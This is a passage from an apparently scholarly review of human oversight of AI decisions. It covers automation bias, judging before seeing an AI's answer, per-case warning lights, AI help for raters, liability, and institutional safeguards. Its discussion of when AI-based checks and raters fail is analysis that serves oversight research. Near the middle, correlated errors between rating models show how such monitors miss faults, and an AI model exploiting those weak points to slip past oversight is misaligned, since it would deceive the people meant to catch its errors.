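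*What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017), a more recent review, is more positive about some courses. It concludes that focused workshops for professionals are especially effective at improving business ethics, but it also reports considerable problems with the measures that evaluators used. The workshops were also compared with courses that may have differed in other ways. For instance, a workshop for experienced bankers may attract people who already want to change how they work, and its test may resemble the exercises more closely than a university exam would.

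If an employer gives all its staff a course and tests their ethical sensitivity before and after, it could mistake other changes in scores for the effect of training, even if the test is a good one. Scores can change between two sittings without any teaching, as they did on Clarkeburn's science test. Testing a randomly chosen group that didn't take the course would show how much scores changed anyway.

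These reviews also cover courses in business and science, not courses for people who oversee AI systems. A banker who learns to recognise a conflict of interest may not notice that a lending tool penalises people who have recently been ill. The tool's polished recommendation may also make the ethical question seem settled.

### The case for general education

Lessons about AI have limited effects, as Xie and Cullen would probably expect, because they consider knowledge of AI insufficient without ethical judgement. Their proposal for schools includes teaching how digital systems shape what people perceive and do. For fields such as healthcare and public administration, they suggest practice with scenarios and group deliberation.

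The research supports the professional part of this proposal more than the general part. Scenarios resemble the focused workshops that did well in business ethics and the practice that made participants check an automated aid more carefully. Xie and Cullen expect broad abilities to carry over from one technology to the next, but in the Berlin simulation, practice with one kind of failure did not carry over even to another kind of failure in the same aid.

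General education might still work. A school that spends ten years teaching pupils to question claims gives them far more practice, in many more settings, than a four-minute text or a two-hour workshop. That variety could make the skill transfer. The short experiments provide no evidence for or against this.

Xie and Cullen's framework includes metacognitive awareness, the ability to reflect on one's own thinking and judgement. Clerc and colleagues measured this with a questionnaire, but the scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with how well pupils solved the science problems with a chatbot. The questionnaire asked pupils to describe themselves, so it may be a poor measure of what they do. Anyone teaching this ability would need a better measure to tell whether a course had improved it.

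### A trial that could settle more

A completed trial in China, reported in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026), comes close to testing Xie and Cullen's argument. It involved 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational institutions in Chongqing. A computer randomly assigned whole classes to train with or without access to AI, and with or without a structured method for making decisions. Students using the method define the decision, review the evidence, assess alternatives, clarify their criteria, and then act and update. Students had four weekly 45-minute sessions, with less help from the method each time.

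After the help ended, students judged ten pieces of career advice from an AI. Some were correct, while others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the relevant values or lacked necessary information. An answer counted as appropriate only if the student's action, final judgement and explanation all fitted the case. Including correct advice helps prevent the test from rewarding students who simply distrust the AI. The advice that conflicted with values resembles the accurate but unsuitable outputs that Xie and Cullen discuss. A later test examined whether students could still apply the method without help.

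The registry entry gives no results, and Xiong registered the study only after it had ended. Dropout rates also differed between the groups. In the test of AI advice, 114 of the 120 students trained with both AI and the method took part, compared with 103 of the 120 trained with AI alone. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, the AI-only group would look better than it was. Career advice also raises a different ethical problem from a repayment letter that could make a stranger homeless.

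A trial with working overseers could build on this design by randomly assigning a benefits agency's offices to one of three courses of equal length. Caseworkers in the first would practise pausing, questioning the purpose of a request and considering who might be harmed, in line with Xie and Cullen's proposal. Those in the second would practise on repayment letters, some with hidden hardship, and learn after each one what they had missed. Those in the third would learn how the overpayment tool works. The agency should assign whole offices rather than individual caseworkers because colleagues talk about what they have learned.

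The agency would then plant 20 letters that would cause serious hardship and 20 similar but harmless ones in each caseworker's ordinary work. Half of the hardship letters should involve problems that no course covered. At 40 letters a day, with one planted letter in every 50, the test would take ten weeks. The agency should repeat it with new letters six months later, since a course that works for only a few weeks would need constant repetition. An independent panel, including claimants, should agree on the correct answers before the trial begins.

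Tests of training need to count false alarms. Suppose one group of caseworkers holds 10 of the 20 hardship letters and 5 of the lookalikes, while another holds 16 and 12. The second group protects more claimants from hardship, but its sensitivity (d') is no higher, at about 0.6 compared with 0.7 for the first. Its caseworkers have only become more willing to hold letters, which the agency could have achieved by telling them to hold more.

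A trial of this kind would have to be fairly large. Suppose that caseworkers hold about half of the hardship letters on average, and that their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With only 20 letters each, chance would raise the standard deviation of their observed rates to about 19 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two courses at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the agency would need

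n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (18.7/10)² ≈ 55

caseworkers per course. Colleagues in the same office tend to resemble each other, which makes each additional colleague less informative. If 5 per cent of the variation lay between offices of ten people, the number would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 80. The three courses would then need about 24 offices and 240 caseworkers. Detecting a difference in sensitivity would take more, because the lookalikes add uncertainty of their own.

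The results would strongly support Xie and Cullen's view if the first group had the highest sensitivity after six months, especially for unfamiliar kinds of hardship. If the second group improved only on the kinds it had practised, the agency would have to keep updating its training. The agency could also give a smaller caseload to a randomly chosen half of the offices in each group. If caseworkers with fewer letters noticed more hardship whichever course they had taken, workload would explain part of what might look like a lack of ability.

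Even this trial would test only professional training. To test whether schools can cultivate better oversight, researchers would have to randomly assign schools to different curricula and follow the pupils into work, by which time the AI systems would have changed. A more practical first step would be to wait a year after a course and then test pupils on a kind of AI system that it did not cover.

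## Interfaces and workflows that prompt overseers to think

An interface or workflow can help an overseer while she makes each decision, whereas training has to prepare her for faults she may not meet until months later. It can ask for her own judgement before showing the AI's, warn her about doubtful outputs, offer AI help with the checking, or prompt her with questions. Designers hope these aids will get her to look at the evidence again, but she may also defer to the aids themselves.

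### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

To tell these two effects apart, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use two measures. The first, q0, is people's accuracy on the items that the AI gets wrong. The second, q1, is their accuracy on the items that it gets right. If the AI is right with probability a, people's overall accuracy is

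a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0.

Suppose that an AI is right 90 per cent of the time. An overseer who always copies it has a q1 of 100 per cent and a q0 of zero, and scores 90 per cent overall. A colleague with a q1 of 92 per cent and a q0 of 72 per cent also scores 90 per cent, so overall accuracy does not distinguish them. Yet in every 1,000 outputs, the colleague corrects 72 of the AI's errors and introduces 72 new ones, while the first overseer changes nothing.

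An aid that only makes overseers more willing to disagree with the AI will raise q0 and lower q1, whereas one that increases their sensitivity can raise q0 without lowering q1.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea of cognitive forcing to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements.

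An influential early test with AI advice used photographs of meals. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. In some rounds, the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing rounds, participants had to request it, answer first, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other rounds had no AI. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove. (The middle row is calculated from the other two.)

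| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong (q0) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (q1) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled q0, though people still did much worse on these meals than they would have without any AI. Overall accuracy stayed the same because the gain on the AI's errors roughly cancelled a small loss elsewhere. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more willing to disagree with the AI, and it would be most useful where the AI's errors are much more harmful than the ones people introduce.

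People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64) but not as more difficult. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose an interface by user satisfaction could end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

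Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy mental effort, and concluded that those who enjoy it more benefited more from forcing. This was true of the complete answer, which included the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effort got the complete answer right 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without it, compared with 6 and 3 per cent for the others. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient the AI had overlooked. Forcing may have helped both groups notice the error, though only some people went on to find the best replacement.

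A larger study of the order of advice found less of an effect. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. In half the design, participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and in the other half they saw the suggestion first. Everyone answered twice, and those who started with the AI's suggestion gave their second answer with it hidden.

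Whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's output made little difference to their final accuracy. Compared with those in the same group who saw the output first, lay people who judged first scored 0.5 percentage points higher, and physicians who judged first scored 2 points lower. Both differences could be due to chance. For physicians, the results are consistent with anything from a 9-point loss to a 5-point gain.

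The case for having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer rests on the share of "deferential" participants, meaning those who gave no correct answer on any case the AI got wrong. Among lay people, that share was about 8 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI first, though the difference could be due to chance. Among physicians who also read an explanation written by a language model, it was 19 points higher. After adjustment for differences between the physicians, the gap was 12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from 4 points in the opposite direction to 29 points. This evidence is weaker than a university article about the study, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, suggests when it reports that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer".

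The measure suits physicians badly, because they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5 per cent of the time when working alone. A physician who ignored the AI would therefore have missed both of two such cases about 78 per cent of the time, and the researchers would have called her deferential. The low baseline also weakens the study's claim that physicians resisted wrong advice, since such advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. With the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first in about a third of cases, although the AI was right in roughly 79 per cent. They lost more accuracy by relying on it too little than by relying on it too much.

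Written explanations encouraged agreement more than thought among lay people. When the AI was right, its suggestion raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with a language model's explanation and by 8.6 points without one. When the AI was wrong, its suggestion lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 points without one. The explanations still helped overall because the AI was right in ten of the twelve cases. If these effects stayed the same for a weaker AI, adding explanations to its suggestions would reduce people's overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

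### Why forcing helped in one experiment and not in another

Physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing a failing AI's answer did no better than those who saw it first. The clearest difference from the meal experiment is that the physicians had less to check. The simulated AI in the meal experiment listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who looked at the photograph could see that, say, the rice was missing. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal", so a physician who disagreed had only her own hearing to weigh against a system she believed was 96 per cent accurate. Forcing can make people look again, but this helps only if they can find evidence of a mistake.

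The experiments also compared different things. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three kinds of forcing, only one of which required people to answer first, so the pooled result is not direct evidence for judging first, although the three kinds did not differ detectably. In the skin study, people who saw the AI first had to reconsider each case without it. That step also prompts people to think, so it may have reduced the difference between the groups. The heart-sound experiment had only 24 people in each group, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

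Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes another idea from the skin study, which the study did not test. A doctor would propose a diagnosis, and the AI would then point out other conditions to consider. This would give the doctor something specific to check instead of a competing diagnosis.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that judging first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer. It also leaves a record of what the overseer thought before she saw the AI's answer. A hospital could use this record to find out how often she gives up a correct diagnosis, which it could not learn from her final answers alone.

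All of these methods take time, which limits how widely an organisation can use them. A 30-second wait adds 20 minutes to a day of 40 letters, but more than eight hours to a day of 1,000 outputs. An organisation with that many outputs would have to choose which ones to delay.

### Warnings about single cases

A cue on each case could show the overseer where to slow down. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. The trial's registration required doctors to have at least ten hours of earlier training in using language models.

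Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also received two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations of the system. The other was a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green traffic light. These ratings were based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

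Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that flawed recommendations lowered trained doctors' scores by 11.6 points. If the two trials are comparable, the cues would offset a large part of such a loss, but the interval also allows for a very small benefit.

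The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, because a doctor can use a benchmark score to estimate how often errors occur but not to locate them. The 7.6 points are also an average over flawed and sound recommendations. A gain of 20 points on the flawed ones and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would produce almost the same figure.

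The average also doesn't show how doctors respond when the light is wrong. A green light on a wrong recommendation could reassure a doctor who was about to question it, and a red light on a correct one could lead her to reject it. Suppose doctors catch 50 per cent of wrong recommendations without a light, 80 per cent when the light is red and 30 per cent when it is green. If the light turns red for 90 of 100 wrong recommendations, they catch 75. If it turns red for only 30, they catch 45, fewer than the 50 they would catch without a light.

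The traffic light is most likely to fail when the rating models make the same mistake as the model they rate. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies, against 0.41 between the errors of people and models, where zero would mean that the errors were unrelated. If two judges are each wrong on 35 per cent of items, a correlation of 0.60 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent at a correlation of 0.41. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although a traffic light could do better than these figures suggest, because rating an answer may be easier than producing one.

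The trial used deliberate errors, which may have made the light look more effective than it is. A language model removed all the errors that Peh and colleagues planted, but mistakes that a model makes on its own may be harder for similar models to detect. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's own errors and report the doctors' scores separately for each colour of light, on both right and wrong recommendations.

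### AI help for the checker

Shi and colleagues studied more extensive help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer was treated as the human judgement.

One aid showed raters three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from deferring to it. The other aid used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to split the task into smaller questions and fill in the answers it was confident about. Raters could change those answers, and they answered the remaining questions themselves.

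The next table compares people's accuracy with and without each aid. It sorts items by whether the same model, answering separately, had been right. (The q1 figures follow from the others that Shi and colleagues report.)

| | Model wrong (q0) | Model right (q1) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, items sorted by Sonnet's answers | 36.7% | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 83.6% | 61.7% |
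| No aid, items sorted by Gemini's answers | 36.2% | 77.6% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 21.8% | 89.1% | 64.5% |

Raters were about as accurate overall with Sonnet's answers as without them, but when they saw the answers they were right on far fewer of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet alone made 347 errors per 1,000 items. Unaided raters answered about 127 of these items correctly, and aided raters about 71. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that the aid had removed almost half of the corrections that human oversight could supply.

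The comparison is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record that raters were assigned to them at random. Some of the gap may come from differences between the raters. Each aid also used a different model, so it is unclear whether the method or the model mattered more. On a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions, perhaps partly because the version that helped raters could not search the web.

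Deference is still a plausible explanation, given how people used the aids. In the deception tasks, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three was correct, raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11 per cent of the time. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

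One item shows how an aid can mislead. Raters chose between two nearly identical replies to a question about the harmful effects of music, one of which ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unaided raters preferred that reply, as the original user had. Both aids argued that the film was irrelevant, and all six aided raters chose the other reply. The argument sounded careful, but none of the raters could see the earlier conversation, which might have explained why the reply mentioned the film.

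People and models made different mistakes, so somebody who always knew whether to trust the unaided raters or Sonnet would have been right on 78 per cent of items, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried to make this choice automatically, mostly by comparing how confident each side was. Across 260 set-ups, the result averaged 0.3 points below always using the better of the two. They had picked tasks on which models often fail, so people would have fewer errors to correct in many real jobs.

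An assistant could instead supply evidence without giving its conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Rishub Jain and others in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. This fits the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, where only the designs with a recommendation shifted people's criterion.

### Questions instead of advice

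*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger et al., 2023) proposes a system that asks a doctor questions about the decision she is planning instead of giving her a recommendation. It might point to a test result that doesn't fit the decision well, or raise a counterargument. A similar system in a benefits office could ask a caseworker, before she approves the widow's letter, what the claimant will do if she cannot pay within 14 days.

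Most work so far concerns which questions to ask. An early prototype generated questions about medical and legal decisions with very little built-in knowledge of either field. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) drew on the Socratic method to sort questions into types, and discussed them with two medical and three educational researchers. These researchers' comments can help designers choose sensible questions, but cannot show whether doctors who answer those questions catch more errors.

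Experiments with related designs have had mixed results. Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that people's judgement improved when an AI framed its explanations as questions. Cabitza and colleagues reported the same year that showing physicians evidence both for and against a decision did not make them more accurate, although the physicians liked the chance to reflect.

None of these trials measured whether an aid helps people notice an ethical question that nobody has pointed out. Shi and colleagues come closest, because some of their items concern safety and fairness. Both aids raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions, based on legislation and medical sources, about when to treat groups of people differently. But on detailed plans for a household robot, raters recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's answers and 84.9 per cent with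 Gemini's smaller questions. They became better at approving safe plans, which suggests they were more willing to approve plans in general. Raters were also told to look for danger, so the task did not test whether they would notice it unprompted.

A reflection machine could give a caseworker a similar hint, but its designers would have to decide when. If a question about hardship appeared with all 40 letters a day, the caseworker would answer it 200 times a week and might soon stop thinking about it. If it appeared only when the file suggested hardship, she would get no prompt for claimants whose troubles are not in the file. The designers could vary the questions and have some appear with randomly chosen letters, so that she sometimes looked for hardship where the software had found no sign of it.

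The benefits office could test this with the planted hardship letters and harmless lookalikes described earlier, by showing the questions to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers. It should also include letters for which the machine shows no questions. Caseworkers who have come to rely on the questions might take a lack of them as a sign that a letter is harmless, just as a doctor might take a green light as a sign that all is well.

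## Authority, time and incentives to intervene

An overseer who notices a problem may still let it pass. She may lack the power to stop the system or the time to look into the case. Her employer may require a written reason for changing the system's output but not for accepting it. She may also expect more blame for a mistake if she overrode the system than if she followed it.

### The Polish profiling system

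Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a simple scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) describe in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the program calculated the profile. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most employment programmes, and they could not appeal. Officially, the calculated profile was only advice, because the counsellor could change it.

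Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes.

Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions whose answers were not already in the program's records. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office reported interviews of about seven minutes and 60 to 70 people a day, or seven to eight hours of interviewing. A counsellor there who wrote a justification would have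 had to take the time from another interview.

These figures do not show how many profiles were wrong, so 0.58 per cent does not by itself prove a failure. But AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's plan to scrap the system, cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

Counsellors could also influence the profile less visibly, through how they recorded people's answers. They had to fit each answer into a fixed list of options, which the ministry advised them not to show to the person. The list of reasons for difficulty in finding work had 22 entries but left out homelessness and criminal records. Some counsellors recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile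 whatever their score. The override rate therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results. Having to justify overrides may have led counsellors to use some of their judgement when entering data instead, where neither the ministry nor the unemployed person could check it.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on overseers' cognitive limits and neglected their surroundings. The paper sorts the influences on Polish counsellors into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The national figures don't show the separate effect of each influence, because counsellors faced the heavy caseload, the written justification and the warning at once. A later government withdrew the system because the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled, on procedural grounds, that it violated data protection standards.

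### Blame for disagreeing with the machine

Doctors have much more authority than Polish counsellors, but they can be sued. The Axios report *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments that Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran with mock jurors. In the largest, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

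| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

When the AI had found the chest abnormality, 79 per cent of participants sided with the patient. Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

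A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI warning therefore risks more than one who makes the same mistake alone. Suppose the personal penalty for a miss is proportional to the chance of losing in court. The AI's warning then multiplies that penalty by 73/56, or about 1.3. For a radiologist with a sensitivity (d') of 1.5, this lowers the best criterion by ln 1.3 / 1.5, or just under 0.2, which is a modest incentive to accept the warning and order another scan. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

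Radiologists may reduce the penalty by reading the scan before they see the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026) reports an experiment in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged correctly. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75 per cent of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient. This fell to 53 per cent (74 of 140) when he had read it once without the AI and again with it, a difference of 22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the result when no AI is involved.

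The experiment cannot show whether participants valued the independent first reading or just that the radiologist had looked twice. Either way, it gives hospitals a new reason to have doctors make their own judgment first. That order did not clearly improve accuracy in the experiments with skin photographs and heart sounds, but it might make doctors less afraid to disagree with the AI. It also takes time, and Bettelheim asks whether doctors have enough.

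Experts judge their colleagues in a similar way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. Her doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose, which either followed standard care or departed from it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

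| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated 0.42 points higher when the AI supported the dose they chose, whether or not it was standard, and 0.29 points higher when they gave standard care. They were rated lowest when they gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. German physicians also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it (5.31 against 6.03). Their view matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. German lay people gave the AI less weight when the dose was nonstandard.

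Even the lowest of these averages is above the midpoint of the scale, and the ratings don't show how a court would rule. The patient had already come to harm in all three experiments, so the results cannot show how often disagreeing with an AI leads to a lawsuit. Nor did anyone measure whether doctors change their decisions because of the risk of being sued. Real cases are only starting to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

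The American Medical Association wants laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Blanket protection would remove the fear of disagreeing with the AI, but also one reason to check its work. Lawmakers could instead protect only clinicians who recorded their own judgement and reasons. The same review recommends that clinicians be able to justify both accepting and rejecting an AI's advice, and record why. Clinicians would then have to explain agreement as fully as disagreement, unlike in Poland.

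### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This shields the system and its makers from much of the blame, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, accounts of operator error drew attention away from controls and automation that had made the situation hard to understand.

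*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a more recent case. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

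The investigators were partly to blame, because they could have checked the match more carefully, as Green accepts. An overseer is in a moral crumple zone to the extent that she lacks the information she needs or what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Misplaced blame also makes the next failure more likely, because disciplining two officers does not improve the software.

### Policies that assume a capable overseer

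Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection:

- An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each one without reading it.
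- Officials with discretion often use it badly. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.
- "Meaningful" oversight is supposed to come from the power to override, an understanding of the algorithm and attention to all relevant information. According to Green, the first two have not reliably improved decisions, and the third is very hard to achieve.

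European guidance rejects involvement that is only a "token gesture", but *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes human involvement meaningful.

Green also objects that these policies legitimise flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is what worried the court. Because judges were expected to use their own judgement, the court could avoid deciding whether the score was good enough to use.

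Ben Green's claim that people cannot perform the oversight expected of them is too strong if it means that they never can. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he treats the best achievable level of oversight as an open question. Poor overrides also don't prove that a tool makes decisions worse overall. Green and Chen's risk score helped participants even though they tended to make the predictions worse when they departed from it. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that no agency should assume its overseers are effective until it has tested them.

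The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The flawed assumptions it lists include the following:

- Automated systems will operate only in the conditions they were designed for.
- They will hand control to a person when a case is unusual.
- Automation does not influence human judgement.
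- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- Humans and machines work better together.

On authority, the EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to intervene because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right. Its example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised the regulator but had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

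### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would then publish the justification and wait for democratic review and approval. Under this proposal, the Polish ministry would have had to show that counsellors could correct a profile in a five-minute interview and explain its scoring rules, which it refused to disclose until a court ruled against it in 2016.

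Requiring a review panel to approve a tool before launch has weaknesses. The panel may know less about the work than the agency does and approve whatever the agency recommends. Evidence from before the launch goes out of date when the software or the caseload changes. Delaying a launch also does harm if officials make worse decisions without the tool than with it. And a panel that approves a tool for finding overpayments won't see the letters sent in individual cases, so somebody still has to review those cases. Temporary approval, with a new test before each renewal, would address the outdated evidence but not the other problems.

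In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and he draws on democratic theory for safeguards. Democracies use elections, courts and a free press to limit the damage bad rulers can do, so they do not have to rely on finding trustworthy ones. Laux proposes similar principles for overseers, including a duty to give reasons, collective decisions, limited terms and powers, transparency, and review by courts. He also distinguishes oversight in which a decision needs a human to take effect from oversight in which a human can correct a decision already made, because the two need different safeguards.

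In a benefits office, this could mean that two caseworkers review the harshest letters, that staff rotate through the role, and that an outsider reads a sample of their reasons. Collective decisions help only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 40 per cent of faults, both will miss 16 per cent. If both defer to the same AI recommendation, they may miss the same faults, in which case the second reviewer adds very little. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking too.

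### Patterns across cases

Organisations can also notice problems that no one reviewing single cases can see. Suppose 50 caseworkers each hold back one letter a month because it relies on an outdated rule. Each may think the letter is an oddity, but a manager who reads the log will see 50 holds with the same cause. If the caseworkers catch only half of these letters, another 50 go out every month, and correcting the rule will stop those too.

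The log has to contain the reason for each hold, and overseers should be able to record it in seconds, for example by choosing from a short list with room for other reasons. The Polish questionnaire had no option for homelessness, so its data could not show how the system treated homeless people. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective. Override rates and review times can help with this assessment if planted cases show how many faults overseers miss.

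Somebody must also have the power and the will to act on the results. Within about two years of the launch, the Polish ministry's statistics had revealed that the interviews were very short and changes were rare, but the system stayed in use until 2019.

### Oversight as a job

Even overseers with authority and time may stop trying if the work is dull or seems pointless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses, to concentrate on borderline marks, or to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

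Participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master skills, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they derived 12 considerations for designing oversight interfaces.

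The workshops show what a few experts want, and a 20-minute exercise cannot reproduce months of monotonous work. Satisfaction also does not reliably indicate effectiveness, as in the meal experiment. Someone who checks only the tests she enjoys may miss the worst errors in the others. An employer who redesigns the job should therefore measure both how long overseers stay motivated and how many faults they catch.

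### What remains of the other explanations

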